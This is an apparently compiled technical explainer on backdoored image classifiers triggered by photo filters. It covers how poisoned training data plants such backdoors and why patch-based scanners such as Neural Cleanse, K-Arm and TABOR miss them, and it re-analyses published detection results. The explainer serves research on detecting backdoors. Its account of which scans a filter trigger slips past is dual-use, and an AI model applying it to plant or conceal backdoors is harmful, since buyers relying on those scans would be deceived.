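# Filter-triggered backdoors in image models and how to detect them

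## What a filter trigger is and how it differs from a patch

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as kinds of traffic sign. A backdoor, often called a Trojan, is behaviour that someone has trained into the network and that stays hidden until a particular change, the trigger, appears in the input. A classifier with a backdoor may recognise every ordinary stop sign but classify any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

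*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations to 2017. Early triggers were mostly patches of fixed appearance, like the sticker, but a change to the whole picture also works. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a paper on scanning networks for backdoors, used two Instagram photo filters as triggers. The models assigned around 99% of the filtered pictures to the attacker's chosen class, with no loss of accuracy on normal pictures. Filter triggers make vetting a model harder because many scanners search for a patch.

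### How a backdoor enters through the training images

A classifier learns from pairs of an image and a label, and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Anyone who supplies some of the pairs can influence what the network learns. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues) describes an adversary who adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them and labels each one "speed limit sign". Researchers call this poisoning the training data.

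With a filter the steps are the same. The attacker picks a source class (stop signs), a target class (speed limit signs) and a filter (sepia, say), copies some of the stop-sign pictures, runs the copies through the filter, relabels them as speed limit signs and mixes them in with the untouched data. Training then goes ahead as usual. Guo and colleagues write its objective as

θ = argmin [ Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean pairs + Σ L(f(x̃), ỹ) over the poisoned pairs ]

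where θ stands for the network's weights, f(x) for its output on image x, and L for the loss, the penalty for an answer that departs from the label. The tilde marks a poisoned image and its false label. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. The weights that make both sums small are weights that classify a picture by its content when the filter is absent and send it to the target class when the filter is present.

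According to *TAD* (2021), a paper on detecting backdoored models from their outputs, the poisoned share is typically 20% of the training data or less. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack on face recognition in which 50 poisoned pictures were enough when the trigger was a pattern such as a pair of glasses. Some sources count the share within the target class instead, which gives larger numbers for the same attack. For example, if there are 20 classes of equal size and half of the pictures under one label are poisoned, the poisoned share of the whole training set is 2.5%.

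An attacker needs the finished model to be about as accurate on clean images as it would have been without the poisoning, or the buyer will reject it. The attacker also needs a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues compute this rate over triggered images from every class except the target.

That way of counting suits a universal trigger, which makes the model classify images of any class as the target class. Other triggers are class-specific. For example, the sepia filter makes the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs but doesn't affect how it classifies yield signs. Suppose a model has ten classes, with equally many test images in each, and a class-specific backdoor that always works on its one source class. Its attack success rate over all nine non-target classes is about 11%. The rate for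 such a backdoor is meaningful only if it is measured on the source class alone.

To make a trigger class-specific, an attacker can use what Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FREEEAGLE*, describe as "cover samples", which are images from other classes that carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. For example, the attacker also applies the sepia filter to yield signs but still labels them as yield signs. The network then has to combine the filter with the image's content instead of treating every brownish picture as a speed limit sign. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target class and makes the backdoor harder to detect. Fu and colleagues use face recognition to explain why an attacker might choose one type of trigger over the other. An attacker who wants to sell anyone a way past the system will choose a universal trigger, while one who wants to remain the only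 person able to use the backdoor, even after others discover the trigger, does better with a class-specific one.

Backdoors that Fu and colleagues call class-agnostic are called "global" or "universal" elsewhere, and class-specific backdoors are also called "class-conditional", "constrained" or "partial". Either type can use a patch or a filter as its trigger.

### What the defender has

The user usually buys or downloads the model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, assume that a third party develops the model and the buyer has to validate it. Guo and colleagues call the corresponding threat model "full control" because the attacker trains the model and can interfere with every step, while the user can act only on the finished model.

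A defender in this position has no training data, so cannot search it for brownish stop signs with the wrong label. The defender also doesn't know the trigger, the source class or the target class, or even whether there is a backdoor. The defender has only the model and perhaps a few clean images. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, a set of 1,104 traffic-sign classifiers that the US standards institute built for TrojAI, comes with 10 or 20 example images per class, drawn from the same distribution as the training images but not used in training. The models have between 5 and 25 classes, so each comes with between 50 and 500 images.

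In practice, a defender may have fewer images. Liu and colleagues point to public model collections with a single test image per class, and Fu and colleagues assume no images at all, because people often upload models to sharing platforms without any. Access to the model also varies, since white-box methods read the weights and the values inside the network, while black-box methods can only submit images and see the model's outputs.

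Testing a classifier's accuracy on clean images will not reveal whether it has a backdoor. All of NIST's classifiers score above 99% on such images, and half of them have a backdoor.

### A fixed pattern and a fixed function

Write x for a clean image and x' for the same image with the trigger. For a patch, Li and colleagues give the formula

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

The mask m is a grid of the same size as the image, with 1 wherever the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The pattern p holds the patch's colours, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel survives, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. In the simplest case m and p are the same for every image. (Some attacks move the patch about, as one would with a real sticker, but its appearance still comes from p.)

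For a filter there is neither mask nor pattern:

x' = T(x)

A filter trigger T is a fixed function from images to images, and the pixel changes it makes can vary with the image. A patch is also a function from images to images, and Li and colleagues define backdoors in general with a trigger function of this kind. With a patch, however, the output inside the mask doesn't depend on the input.

An ordinary sepia filter shows the difference in numbers. It computes the new red, green and blue values of each pixel from the old ones:

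R' = 0.393R + 0.769G + 0.189B

G' = 0.349R + 0.686G + 0.168B

B' = 0.272R + 0.534G + 0.131B

Values run from 0 to 255, and anything above 255 becomes 255. The table shows how this filter changes four pixels and how a plain yellow patch would change the same four.

| Original pixel (R, G, B) | After the sepia filter | Change made by the filter | Under the yellow patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (200, 120, 60), orange-brown | (182, 162, 126) | (−18, +42, +66) | (255, 255, 0) |
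| (100, 100, 100), mid-grey | (135, 120, 94) | (+35, +20, −6) | (255, 255, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0), black | (0, 0, 0) | none | (255, 255, 0) |
| (255, 255, 255), white | (255, 255, 239) | (0, 0, −16) | (255, 255, 0) |

The sepia filter lowers the orange-brown pixel's red value and raises its blue value. It does the opposite to the grey pixel and leaves the black pixel unchanged. So no single difference image, added to every photograph, would produce the sepia look. But the filter applies the same rule to every pixel, and nine coefficients describe that rule completely.

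*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) draws the same contrast, noting that a filter's effect depends on the underlying image and covers all of it, whereas an "additive" trigger adds the same thing to every input. "Additive" describes a patch only loosely, because a patch leaves the same pixels in every image but the change it makes depends on what was there before. A yellow patch, for example, changes black pixels more than white ones.

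The two triggers also differ in how much of the image they change. NIST's patches are polygons with 3 to 12 sides that cover between 2% and 25% of the image. The classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a patch replaces roughly 1,000 to 12,500 of the 50,176 pixels. A filter recomputes every pixel, though its description may be very short.

*An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes patch and filter triggers with one formula. Inside the affected region, each triggered pixel equals C + θx, where x is the original pixel, C is a colour value and θ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting θ to 0 removes the original pixel and gives a patch, while a larger θ lets the original show through. The formula covers fading and tinting, but with a fixed C it does not cover sepia, because it treats each colour channel separately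 and sepia's new red value depends on the original green and blue. T(x) has to stand for all of these filters, and for others that fit the formula even less well. Many photo filters darken the corners, so the result depends on a pixel's position as well as its colour, and some adjust contrast based on the whole picture.

### The five filters used in TrojAI

Most published work on detecting filter triggers draws on a short list of filters. NIST names five for its models: Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster. Reese and colleagues call them "instagram-triggers".

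Liu and colleagues say Gotham turns a picture black and white, with high contrast and bluish undertones. Zhang and colleagues say Kelvin gives a super-saturated image with a strong sepia effect. Lomo takes its name from a Russian film camera. Zhang and colleagues call Toaster a "Date Night" filter but don't describe its visual effect. Liu and colleagues say Nashville makes the image yellowish and raises the contrast, while Zhang and colleagues call its palette pastel and slightly pink.

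The disagreement is harmless as a matter of taste, but a filter's code, not its name, defines T. NIST lists each filter as a named software transform, such as GothamFilterXForm, and another program's Nashville filter may well compute a different function.

These filters alter images enough to affect even software that nobody has tampered with. For *Where to be wary*, a study of photo privacy, Choi, Larson and colleagues (2016) built a system that worked out where a photograph was taken by matching it against 8.5 million others. The system located one photograph correctly until they applied the Lomo filter, and another until they applied Toaster. A change in output after filtering therefore does not by itself prove that a model has a backdoor.

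NIST's synthetic training scenes also include image noise and varying amounts of rain and fog, which affect the picture broadly but don't change the correct label. A model with a filter backdoor has therefore learned to ignore these changes while reacting to its trigger filter.

### What "feature space" refers to

To use a filter trigger, an attacker applies the filter to an ordinary image file and submits it like any other. Papers commonly classify filters as "feature-space triggers". Features here are activations, the numbers that an inner layer of the network computes for a given input, so the name can wrongly suggest that the attacker changes those numbers directly. Fu and colleagues write that the injection of such a trigger is "conducted in the feature-space", but their own filter triggers, a vintage-style photo filter for colour images and a colour negative for grey ones, both operate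 on pixels.

Liu and colleagues introduced the label in contrast to "pixel space", and it makes more sense as a description of what stays constant across images. A patch adds a fixed pixel pattern, whereas a filter changes the pixels differently in each image. Filtered images share the function that produced them and, inside a backdoored network, a pattern in the activations.

The inner pattern forms during training, when the network receives many filtered pictures under one label. To fit that label, the network has to find something the pictures share, such as a colour cast or a certain contrast, and connect it with the target class. After training, some activations respond to the filter in much the same way whatever the picture shows.

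A patch also produces constant activation patterns inside the model, so these patterns don't distinguish it from a filter. The scanner of Liu and colleagues in fact relies on the assumption that any backdoor compromises some inner neurons, whatever its trigger. The difference is that a filter adds no constant pattern to the pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues draw the same contrast in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, between static patterns in the input and image style transformations.

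### Where authors draw the line

Photo filters share the label with several other kinds of trigger. Makeup transfer repaints a face in the style of a reference picture, and *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) uses it to fool face recognition. Style transfer restyles a whole scene, and *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a style learned by a generative network instead of a ready-made filter. Image warping shifts pixels slightly. A natural trigger is a feature of the scene itself. In an example from Fu and colleagues, the model recognises sheep correctly but reports a wolf when the sheep stands in a green meadow. Their composite trigger combines two ordinary classes, so that the model assigns a picture that is half car and half frog to a third class.

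Fu and colleagues class filters, natural triggers and composites as feature-space triggers, and patches and blended patterns as pixel-space triggers. Blending lays a faint fixed picture t over the whole image x, giving x' = αt + (1 − α)x, where α sets the picture's strength. Although a blended trigger covers the whole image, as a filter does, Fu and colleagues class it as pixel-space because the operation is fixed and independent of the image's content, while the pixel changes a filter makes vary between images.

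The reasoning does not quite hold. With α at 0.2 and a pattern value of 100, a pixel value of 200 falls by 20 and a pixel value of 50 rises by 10, so the changes vary under blending too. The sepia operation is also as fixed as blending. A firmer criterion would be whether the trigger is itself a picture that could be printed, which is true of patches and blended patterns but not of filters. This is also the difference that matters to a defender who hopes to reconstruct the trigger.

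*TAD* instead sorts triggers by extent, separating those that replace the pixels of one region from filters, which change the colour value of every pixel. In its successor, Zhang and colleagues sort them by "insertion space", assigning patches to the input space and filters to the feature space.

Reese and colleagues instead start from "spectral" triggers, which depend on colour. A red polygon activates the backdoor, but a blue one of the same shape does not. Extending the colour condition from a polygon to the whole image gives an Instagram trigger. Under this scheme, a sepia filter is closer to the red polygon than to sheep in meadows.

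Cheng and colleagues count both Instagram filters and patches among the "simple input transformations", and set their own learned styles apart from both. Sun and colleagues include warping among the pixel-level attacks, although a warp's pixel changes depend on the image as much as a filter's do.

A claim that a detector handles feature-space triggers can mean anything from five known photo filters to learned styles, so readers have to check which triggers it was tested on. A filter or a warp is a function T that a defender could in principle apply to any clean image to see whether the model's answer changes. With a natural trigger, the attacker only selects photographs that already contain the meadow, and a composite trigger needs a second picture of the right class. In both cases, there is no such function for methods that search for T to find.

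## Why scanners built for patches miss filters

A defender with only the model and a few clean images can still use optimisation to search for a trigger, a change to the images that makes the model assign them all to one class. Researchers call this trigger inversion, and Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds. The search needs a formula for the changes it may try, and the early scanners used the formula for a patch, with its mask and pattern.

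### How Neural Cleanse works

Much of the later work builds on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which is based on the premise that a backdoor creates a shortcut between classes. Making a clean model classify every picture as a speed limit sign requires repainting a good part of each picture. In a model with a patch backdoor, adding the patch is enough. The smallest change that sends all images to the target class is therefore no larger than the patch, while the other classes should need much larger changes.

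The scanner measures this for every class in turn. For a class t it solves

minimise over m and p: Σ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + λ|m|

The sum runs over the clean images x, and each term is small when the model assigns the altered image to class t. The second part, |m|, is the sum of the mask's entries. Each entry can take any value from 0 to 1, so the optimiser can adjust it gradually. The same value applies to all three colour channels of a pixel. The weight λ controls how strongly large masks are penalised. The scanner adjusts λ during the optimisation to keep more than 99% of the altered images assigned to class t.

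A model with N classes yields N masks. The scanner then compares their sizes, using an anomaly index:

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here s is the size of one mask, and the median is taken over all N sizes. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The method uses medians instead of averages because one extreme value barely changes a median. The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The scanner flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

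Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The triggers in the other two were a square and a watermark, each covering 7%. All six models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. The scan was less precise in identifying the target class. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right one along with 23 untampered ones.

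### A worked example with ten classes

Suppose a model sorts 224-by-224-pixel images into ten classes, and a patch covering 5% of any image makes the model put it in class 10. The patch covers about 2,509 of the 50,176 pixels, and the search for class 10 finds a mask of that size. Suppose the searches for the other nine classes find masks with these invented sizes, in pixels: 9,200, 10,400, 11,100, 11,800, 12,300, 12,900, 13,500, 14,600 and 15,500.

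The median of the ten sizes is 12,050 and the MAD is 1,550. Class 10 lies 9,541 below the median, so its index is 9,541 / (1.4826 × 1,550), or 4.15, and the scanner flags it. (Actual masks often come out smaller than the planted patch, because the size penalty removes pixels that the model doesn't need. In one of the face models, a square of 576 pixels produced a mask of size 171.)

Suppose the attacker used a sepia filter instead, and the other nine sizes stay the same. The filter recomputes all 50,176 pixels, so it provides no small mask for class 10. The search still returns a mask, because some repainting will push images into any class of any model. That mask would plausibly be of ordinary size, say 11,500. If the search found nothing better than repainting the whole image, the size would be 50,176.

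| Backdoor in class 10 | Mask size for class 10 | Median of the ten sizes | MAD | Index for class 10 | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch covering 5% | 2,509 | 12,050 | 1,550 | 4.15 | Yes |
| Filter, ordinary mask | 11,500 | 12,050 | 1,200 | 0.31 | No |
| Filter, mask over the whole image | 50,176 | 12,600 | 1,750 | 14.48 | No, because it is above the median |

With the ordinary mask, the smallest of the ten sizes is 9,200, which belongs to an untouched class. Its index is 1.60, so the model passes as clean.

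### The assumptions that fail

Scanners built for patches rely on the trigger being small. According to the shortcut argument, the mask for the target class can be no larger than the trigger. That limit is 2,509 pixels for the patch. For a filter it is 50,176 pixels, which is the whole image. No mask in any model can exceed that, so the argument is still true but doesn't help the defender.

Large patches cause the same problem as they grow. Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged a white square on traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels. Once it grew beyond 14 by 14, about 19% of the image, its mask was no longer unusually small and the index fell below the threshold. The limit was 18% in a model for handwritten digits and 39% in the face model with 1,283 classes. They attribute the difference to the number of classes. Moving images from many classes into one without a backdoor takes larger changes,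 so the mask of a larger trigger can still stand out as unusually small.

The search uses one mask for all images, so it looks for the trigger in a single place. This is reasonable for ordinary patches. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained models with a 3-by-3-pixel square in a fixed position. Moving the square by two or three pixels reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. An attacker can train the model to accept the patch in many positions, but the scanner then needs to find only one of them. In a test with nine squares in different positions, all leading to the same class, a single run of Neural Cleanse found one square. Three rounds of scanning and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. A filter has no such position, because the colour change within any small region is only part of what the model learned.

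These scanners use the same mask value m and pattern value p at a given position in every photograph, which would cause problems even if they did not penalise large masks. Take the red channel under the sepia filter of the previous section. Black stays at 0, which requires mp = 0. White stays at 255, which requires (1 − m) × 255 + mp = 255. Both conditions hold only if m = 0, which leaves every pixel at that position unchanged, but the filter raises a mid-grey pixel from 100 to 135. No mask and pattern can therefore reproduce sepia at a position that is black in one photograph, white in another and grey in a third.

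The mask formula also cannot reproduce filters that raise contrast, such as Gotham and Nashville. If two photographs have the values x₁ and x₂ at some position, the formula changes their difference to (1 − m)(x₁ − x₂), which is never larger than the original difference. These filters make many such differences larger.

Neural Cleanse in its basic form also assumes a universal trigger, so it can miss a class-specific one, whether patch or filter. The remedy is to search each pair of source and target classes separately, which Wang, Yao and colleagues did successfully on one digit model. With ten classes, this takes 90 searches instead of ten.

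### What later patch scanners changed

*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents K-Arm, a scanner designed to reduce the time those extra searches take. It keeps the mask, the pattern and the size penalty, but divides its time differently among the searches. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, the problem of spreading a limited budget over options with unknown payoffs. Each possible target class and each ordered pair of classes is one option, or arm, so a ten-class model has 10 + 90 = 100 arms.

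K-Arm first drops arms that look unpromising on clean images. It gives each remaining arm two rounds of optimisation, then repeatedly chooses the arm whose mask has been shrinking fastest or is already smallest. About 30% of its choices are random, so that a target class whose mask shrinks slowly at first can still be chosen. For a pair of classes, it also runs the search in the opposite direction, because two similar traffic signs are easy to confuse in both directions, while a planted backdoor usually works in only one.

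K-Arm's final test is simpler than the anomaly index. It reports a backdoor in a TrojAI model if the smallest mask has a size below 300. On models from the second to fourth TrojAI rounds, K-Arm's best version was right about 89% of the time and took 278 seconds per model on average. Neural Cleanse was right 57% of the time and took about 32,000 seconds.

That comparison involved only clean models and models with polygon triggers. Shen and colleagues declared filter triggers out of scope and removed the filter models because some rival scanners didn't support them. But their TrojAI leaderboard scores do include filter models, and their entry's ROC-AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 in each of the four rounds. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

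Those scores are higher than a scanner that can't detect filter triggers could reach. The training sets for the four rounds contain over 4,000 models, about half of them backdoored, and 3,231 remained after the removal. Close to 800 models, roughly 40% of the backdoored ones, therefore had filter triggers. On such a mix, a scanner that was perfect on polygon triggers and no better than chance on filter triggers would have an ROC-AUC of about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

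The entry must therefore have separated many filter models from clean ones, although the mask search cannot represent a filter. The preliminary check on clean images may have helped. It needs no mask and looks for a class that scores suspiciously high on images of other classes. In a small test on two datasets, this check alone identified every model whose trigger varied from image to image. The leaderboard score combines both types of trigger, so we cannot tell from it whether the check also works for photo filters.

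In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) tailored their scanner even more closely to patches. They found that Neural Cleanse often returned masks that were far too large, scattered over the image or placed on top of the traffic sign, including in clean models. They assumed that the trigger is a geometric shape or a common symbol in a corner of the image, and built their scanner to penalise anything else.

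Two of its penalties almost necessarily rule out filters. One requires the model to classify the picture correctly with the masked region blanked out. A filter changes the whole image, so the mask covers everything and leaves nothing to classify. The other requires the model to recognise the trigger alone on an empty background. A patch passes this test, but a filter has no appearance of its own. For example, applying sepia to a black image gives a black image.

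*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) is meant for defenders who can only submit images and read the outputs. It also describes the trigger as a pattern stamped on the input. Wang, Mei and colleagues group DeepInspect with K-Arm and TABOR as methods that search for a static pattern and limit its size. When they ran the older scanners on small-image classifiers in 2022, K-Arm detected all 20 models with a patch backdoor but none of the 20 with a filter backdoor. TABOR was right about filter backdoors 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

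### When a patch search does flag a filter backdoor

The mask formula can represent some changes to the whole image. If the mask has the same value everywhere and the pattern is a single colour, the formula produces the fades and tints that Zhang and colleagues write as C + θx.

The scanner adds up mask values instead of counting pixels, so a faint tint over the whole image can still have a small mask size. A mask of 0.05 everywhere has a size of 2,509, the same as the opaque patch in the example, and Neural Cleanse would flag it. A mask of 0.3 everywhere has a size of 15,053, close to the largest of the untouched classes, and would not be flagged. Neural Cleanse can therefore catch a filter backdoor if a slight colour cast is enough to activate it. K-Arm's fixed limit rules out almost any tint, because a uniform mask of size 300 has a value of about 0.006 and can change a pixel by at most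 1.5 of its 255 levels.

Removing the size penalty would not help, because the mask could then be 1 everywhere and the pattern would replace the whole picture. The optimiser could simply produce an image of the target class, which the model would assign to that class whether or not it had a backdoor. Every class of every clean model would then appear to have a trigger.

A small patch can also activate a filter backdoor without resembling the filter. *TAD* reports that some models with filter triggers respond to polygons. A patch experiment in Neural Cleanse suggests how. In a face model with a trigger of 3,481 pixels, the search found a mask of size 311 in a different part of the image. It activated the same inner neurons as the real trigger, about half as strongly. A patch of the right colour might similarly activate neurons that learned to respond to sepia.

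Such a match is good enough for a defender who only has to accept or reject the model, but less useful for one who wants to repair it. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried to disable the backdoor in that face model by switching off the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. After they removed 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's original still worked on 87.3%. Retraining the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger cut the original's success rate to 3.7%. Both triggers were patches, and a filter will usually differ more from whatever patch the scanner finds, so blocking images with that patch may not stop images with the filter.

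Some flags are false alarms that happen to fall on a backdoored model. If mask sizes were independent and normally distributed, an untouched class would have an index above 2 on the small side about 2.3% of the time, and about 21% of clean ten-class models would have at least one flagged class. A filter model whose target class goes unnoticed has nearly the same chance of being flagged for an unrelated reason, and the scanner will probably name the wrong class. The share of filter models that a scanner flags therefore means little without its false-alarm rate. In the 2022 tests by Wang, Mei and colleagues, DeepInspect flagged six of the 20 filter models and two of the 20 clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

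## Testing a model against a list of known filters

A defender who knows which filters an attacker might have used can apply each one to the clean images and check whether the model's answers change, without reconstructing the trigger. *TAD* describes a scanner that does this for the five TrojAI filters, and Zhang and colleagues refined it in 2022. Both versions have a patch stage and a filter stage, and they classify a model as clean only if neither stage flags it.

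### The patch stage

The patch stage pastes plain squares onto the clean images, without any optimisation. The squares have a random colour and come in nine sizes, and the scanner counts how many of them make the model predict another class with high confidence. In the 2021 version, the square sits at the centre of the image, and the scanner raises an alarm if more than three sizes of the same colour change the prediction. The 2022 version can also place squares at the centres of the image's four quarters.

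The scanner can use a square to test for polygon triggers because their exact shape hardly matters. When Zhang and colleagues changed the shape but kept the attacker's colour, size and position, the trigger still activated the backdoor 80% to 100% of the time. Changing the colour or size could reduce that rate to zero, so the scanner varies both.

A single random colour exposed 54.14% of the backdoored models. If the colours worked independently, four would expose 1 − 0.4586⁴, or about 96%. But each new colour also gives a clean model another chance to fail the test. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, detection accuracy rose until the fourth colour and then fell.

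### The filter stage

The filter stage runs each class's clean images through all five filters, one class at a time. It discards any answer with a confidence below 0.999 and counts the remaining answers that differ from the image's class. The 2021 version requires the answer to change for every image in a class. This requirement is strict because filters also change some of a clean model's answers, though rarely for every image in a class. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a fixed count, since some filter backdoors don't work on every image.

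The confidence limit makes sense only for probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues describe the model's output as logits, the raw scores that a final step converts into probabilities. Raw scores have no upper limit, and the highest can easily exceed 0.999 even when the model is unsure. A probability of 0.999 is much harder to reach, because even with only two classes, the higher raw score must exceed the other by 6.9.

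In the filter stage, testing a model with 10 classes and 20 images per class takes 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 queries. TrojAI's smallest models, with five classes and 10 images per class, take 250, and the largest, with 25 classes and 20 images per class, take 2,500. In the patch stage, testing four colours and nine sizes on the first model's 200 images takes up to 7,200 queries at one position and up to 28,800 at four positions.

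The patch stage comes first because some filter backdoors also respond to a patch. Zhang and colleagues add that no filter activates a patch backdoor. The order matters less than they suggest, because an alarm in either stage is enough to reject the model. The order can change only the running time and the reported type of trigger, and starting with the filters would be better for both. The filter stage needs fewer queries, and an alarm there would point to a filter, whereas an alarm in the patch stage can come from either type of backdoor.

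### Results on the third TrojAI round

Both papers report results on the third round of TrojAI. NIST's dataset for that round, *image-classification-dec2020*, has 1,008 training models, and NIST tested submitted detectors on other models that it kept hidden. The models cover 23 network architectures. Half have a backdoor, and half of the backdoors use a filter. As in the previous round, NIST varied whether the trigger affects one class, two classes or all of them.

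The new element was adversarial training, in which the model also learns from images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Reese and colleagues explain that this helps to distinguish planted triggers from the weaknesses that any network has. They say false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, often because a detector had flagged a class that the model simply tends to get wrong.

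*TAD* gives separate results for 288 holdout models:

| Models | Printed ROC-AUC | Equivalent number judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 144 clean | 0.8819 | 127 |
| 72 with polygon triggers | 0.8889 | 64 |
| 72 with filter triggers | 0.9167 | 66 |
| All 288 | 0.8924 | 257 |

The first three scores can't be ROC-AUCs. An ROC-AUC compares backdoored models with clean ones, so it can't be calculated for a group of only clean models. The scores match the share of models that the scanner judged correctly, which gives the whole numbers in the last column.

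The cross-entropy losses in the same table confirm this reading. The loss for each model is −ln p, where p is the probability the scanner assigned to the correct verdict. The scanner outputs only two probabilities, one for suspicious models and one for the rest. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, a correct verdict has a loss of 0.105 and a wrong one has a loss of 2.303. With the numbers of correct verdicts above, these values reproduce all four printed losses to within about 0.0001.

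The overall score of 0.8924 is both the share of models classified correctly and the ROC-AUC. When a detector has only two possible outputs, its ROC-AUC is the average of the share of backdoored models it catches and the share of clean models it passes, which here is (130/144 + 127/144) / 2 = 0.8924. The same calculation gives 0.885 for the polygon models and the clean ones, and 0.899 for the filter models and the clean ones. The 0.899 is the figure to compare with other detectors' scores on filter triggers.

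The scanner missed six of the 72 filter models and wrongly flagged 17 of the 144 clean ones, or 12%. It caught only two more filter models than polygon models, too small a difference to show that filters are easier to detect. The patch stage may also have flagged some of the 66 filter models the scanner caught, so the table doesn't show how many the filter stage found.

### Headline scores and run times

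The abstracts of both papers give better numbers than some of their tables do. These are the figures for the models that the institute kept hidden:

| Version | ROC-AUC in the abstract | ROC-AUC on hidden models | Minutes per model in the abstract | Minutes per hidden test model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.91 | 0.906 on 144 test models, 0.892 on 288 holdout models | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| 2022 | 0.93 | 0.903 on 288 test models | not given | 21.5 |

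The 2021 score is a fair rounding of the test result, but the running time is about half of what the test models took. It is close to the fastest batch of training models, at 6.8 minutes each, while the slowest batch took 18.8. (*TAD* counts 144 test models, although NIST gives 288.)

The abstract of the 2022 version gives a score of 0.93, but the score on hidden models was only 0.90. On two batches of 100 training models, Zhang and colleagues reached 0.94 and 0.96, at 39 and 50 minutes per model. They see no overfitting in these results, but we would expect a drop like this on hidden models if the settings fitted the training models too closely.

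They also tested the two types of trigger separately, each time with 75 backdoored and 75 clean training models. The ROC-AUC was 0.95 for polygons and 0.933 for filters. The text describes both sets as polygon models, but a caption identifies the second as filter models. Elsewhere, they report almost 100% accuracy on filter models and call polygons the harder type. The 0.933 is more useful than the near-100% figure because it comes with a known set of models.

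### The comparison with ABS

Zhang and colleagues compare their list-based scanner with ABS, a white-box scanner by Liu and colleagues that examines the network's inner neurons. On 288 models, ABS had the higher ROC-AUC (0.910 against 0.903). Zhang and colleagues consider their scanner better because it had the lower cross-entropy loss (0.318 against 0.355).

The evidence doesn't support ranking either the list-based scanner or ABS above the other. According to Kulp-McDowall of the TrojAI team, the leaderboard began showing a 95% confidence interval for the loss in this round, and the paper gives one for each method. The margins are 0.075 for the list-based scanner and 0.072 for ABS, each about twice the difference between the two losses. The 0.008 difference in ROC-AUC is also inconclusive, because random colours alone can change the list-based scanner's score by 0.02 from one run to the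 next.

The loss also depends on the two probabilities the researchers choose as outputs. If the 2021 scanner had used 0.99 and 0.01 on the holdout models instead of 0.9 and 0.1, its loss would have risen from 0.342 to 0.505, even with the same verdicts. Zhang and colleagues advise tuning these values for each dataset. Part of a drop in loss may therefore come from better-tuned probabilities rather than better detection.

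The comparison shows that querying the model was about as effective as examining its neurons when the defender already knew the possible filters.

### An error in the printed count

In *TAD*, the text and the printed algorithm describe different tests. In the text, the scanner checks each pair of source and target classes for one filter that moves the source images to the target. The algorithm instead keeps a single counter for each source class, adds 1 whenever any filter moves an image to any other class, and raises an alarm when the counter reaches the number of images in the class.

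With 20 images and five filters, the counter can reach 100, but the alarm triggers at 20. Four images that change under all five filters are enough to trigger it, even if the other 16 never change.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this can go wrong. Both models have 20 images in the class, and the second has a backdoor that the Kelvin filter activates.

| Filter | Clean model: images that change class | Clean model: most that go to one class | Backdoored model: images that change class | Backdoored model: most that go to one class |
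|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotham | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Nashville | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kelvin | 5 | 3 | 19 | 19 |
| Lomo | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toaster | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | – | 25 | – |

The printed algorithm flags both the clean model and the backdoored one. In the clean model, no filter moves more than three images to the same class, so nothing there resembles a backdoor. The rule in the text would pass the clean model, but it would also pass the backdoored one, because one image did not change class under the Kelvin filter.

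The pooled counter's false-alarm rate depends heavily on how sensitive the clean model is to filters. Suppose each filtered image has the same chance of a confident change, independently of the others. If that chance is 10%, at least one class in a ten-class model reaches a count of 20, causing a false alarm, about 2% of the time. The false-alarm rate rises to about 68% if the chance is 15%, and a false alarm is almost certain if it is 20%. These rates are only a rough guide, because filtered versions of the same image are not independent. An image that changes under Kelvin is more likely to change under Lomo as well.

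A separate count for each filter and pair of classes solves the problem:

c(q, s, t) = the number of clean images x in class s for which the model assigns T_q(x) to class t with a confidence of at least 0.999

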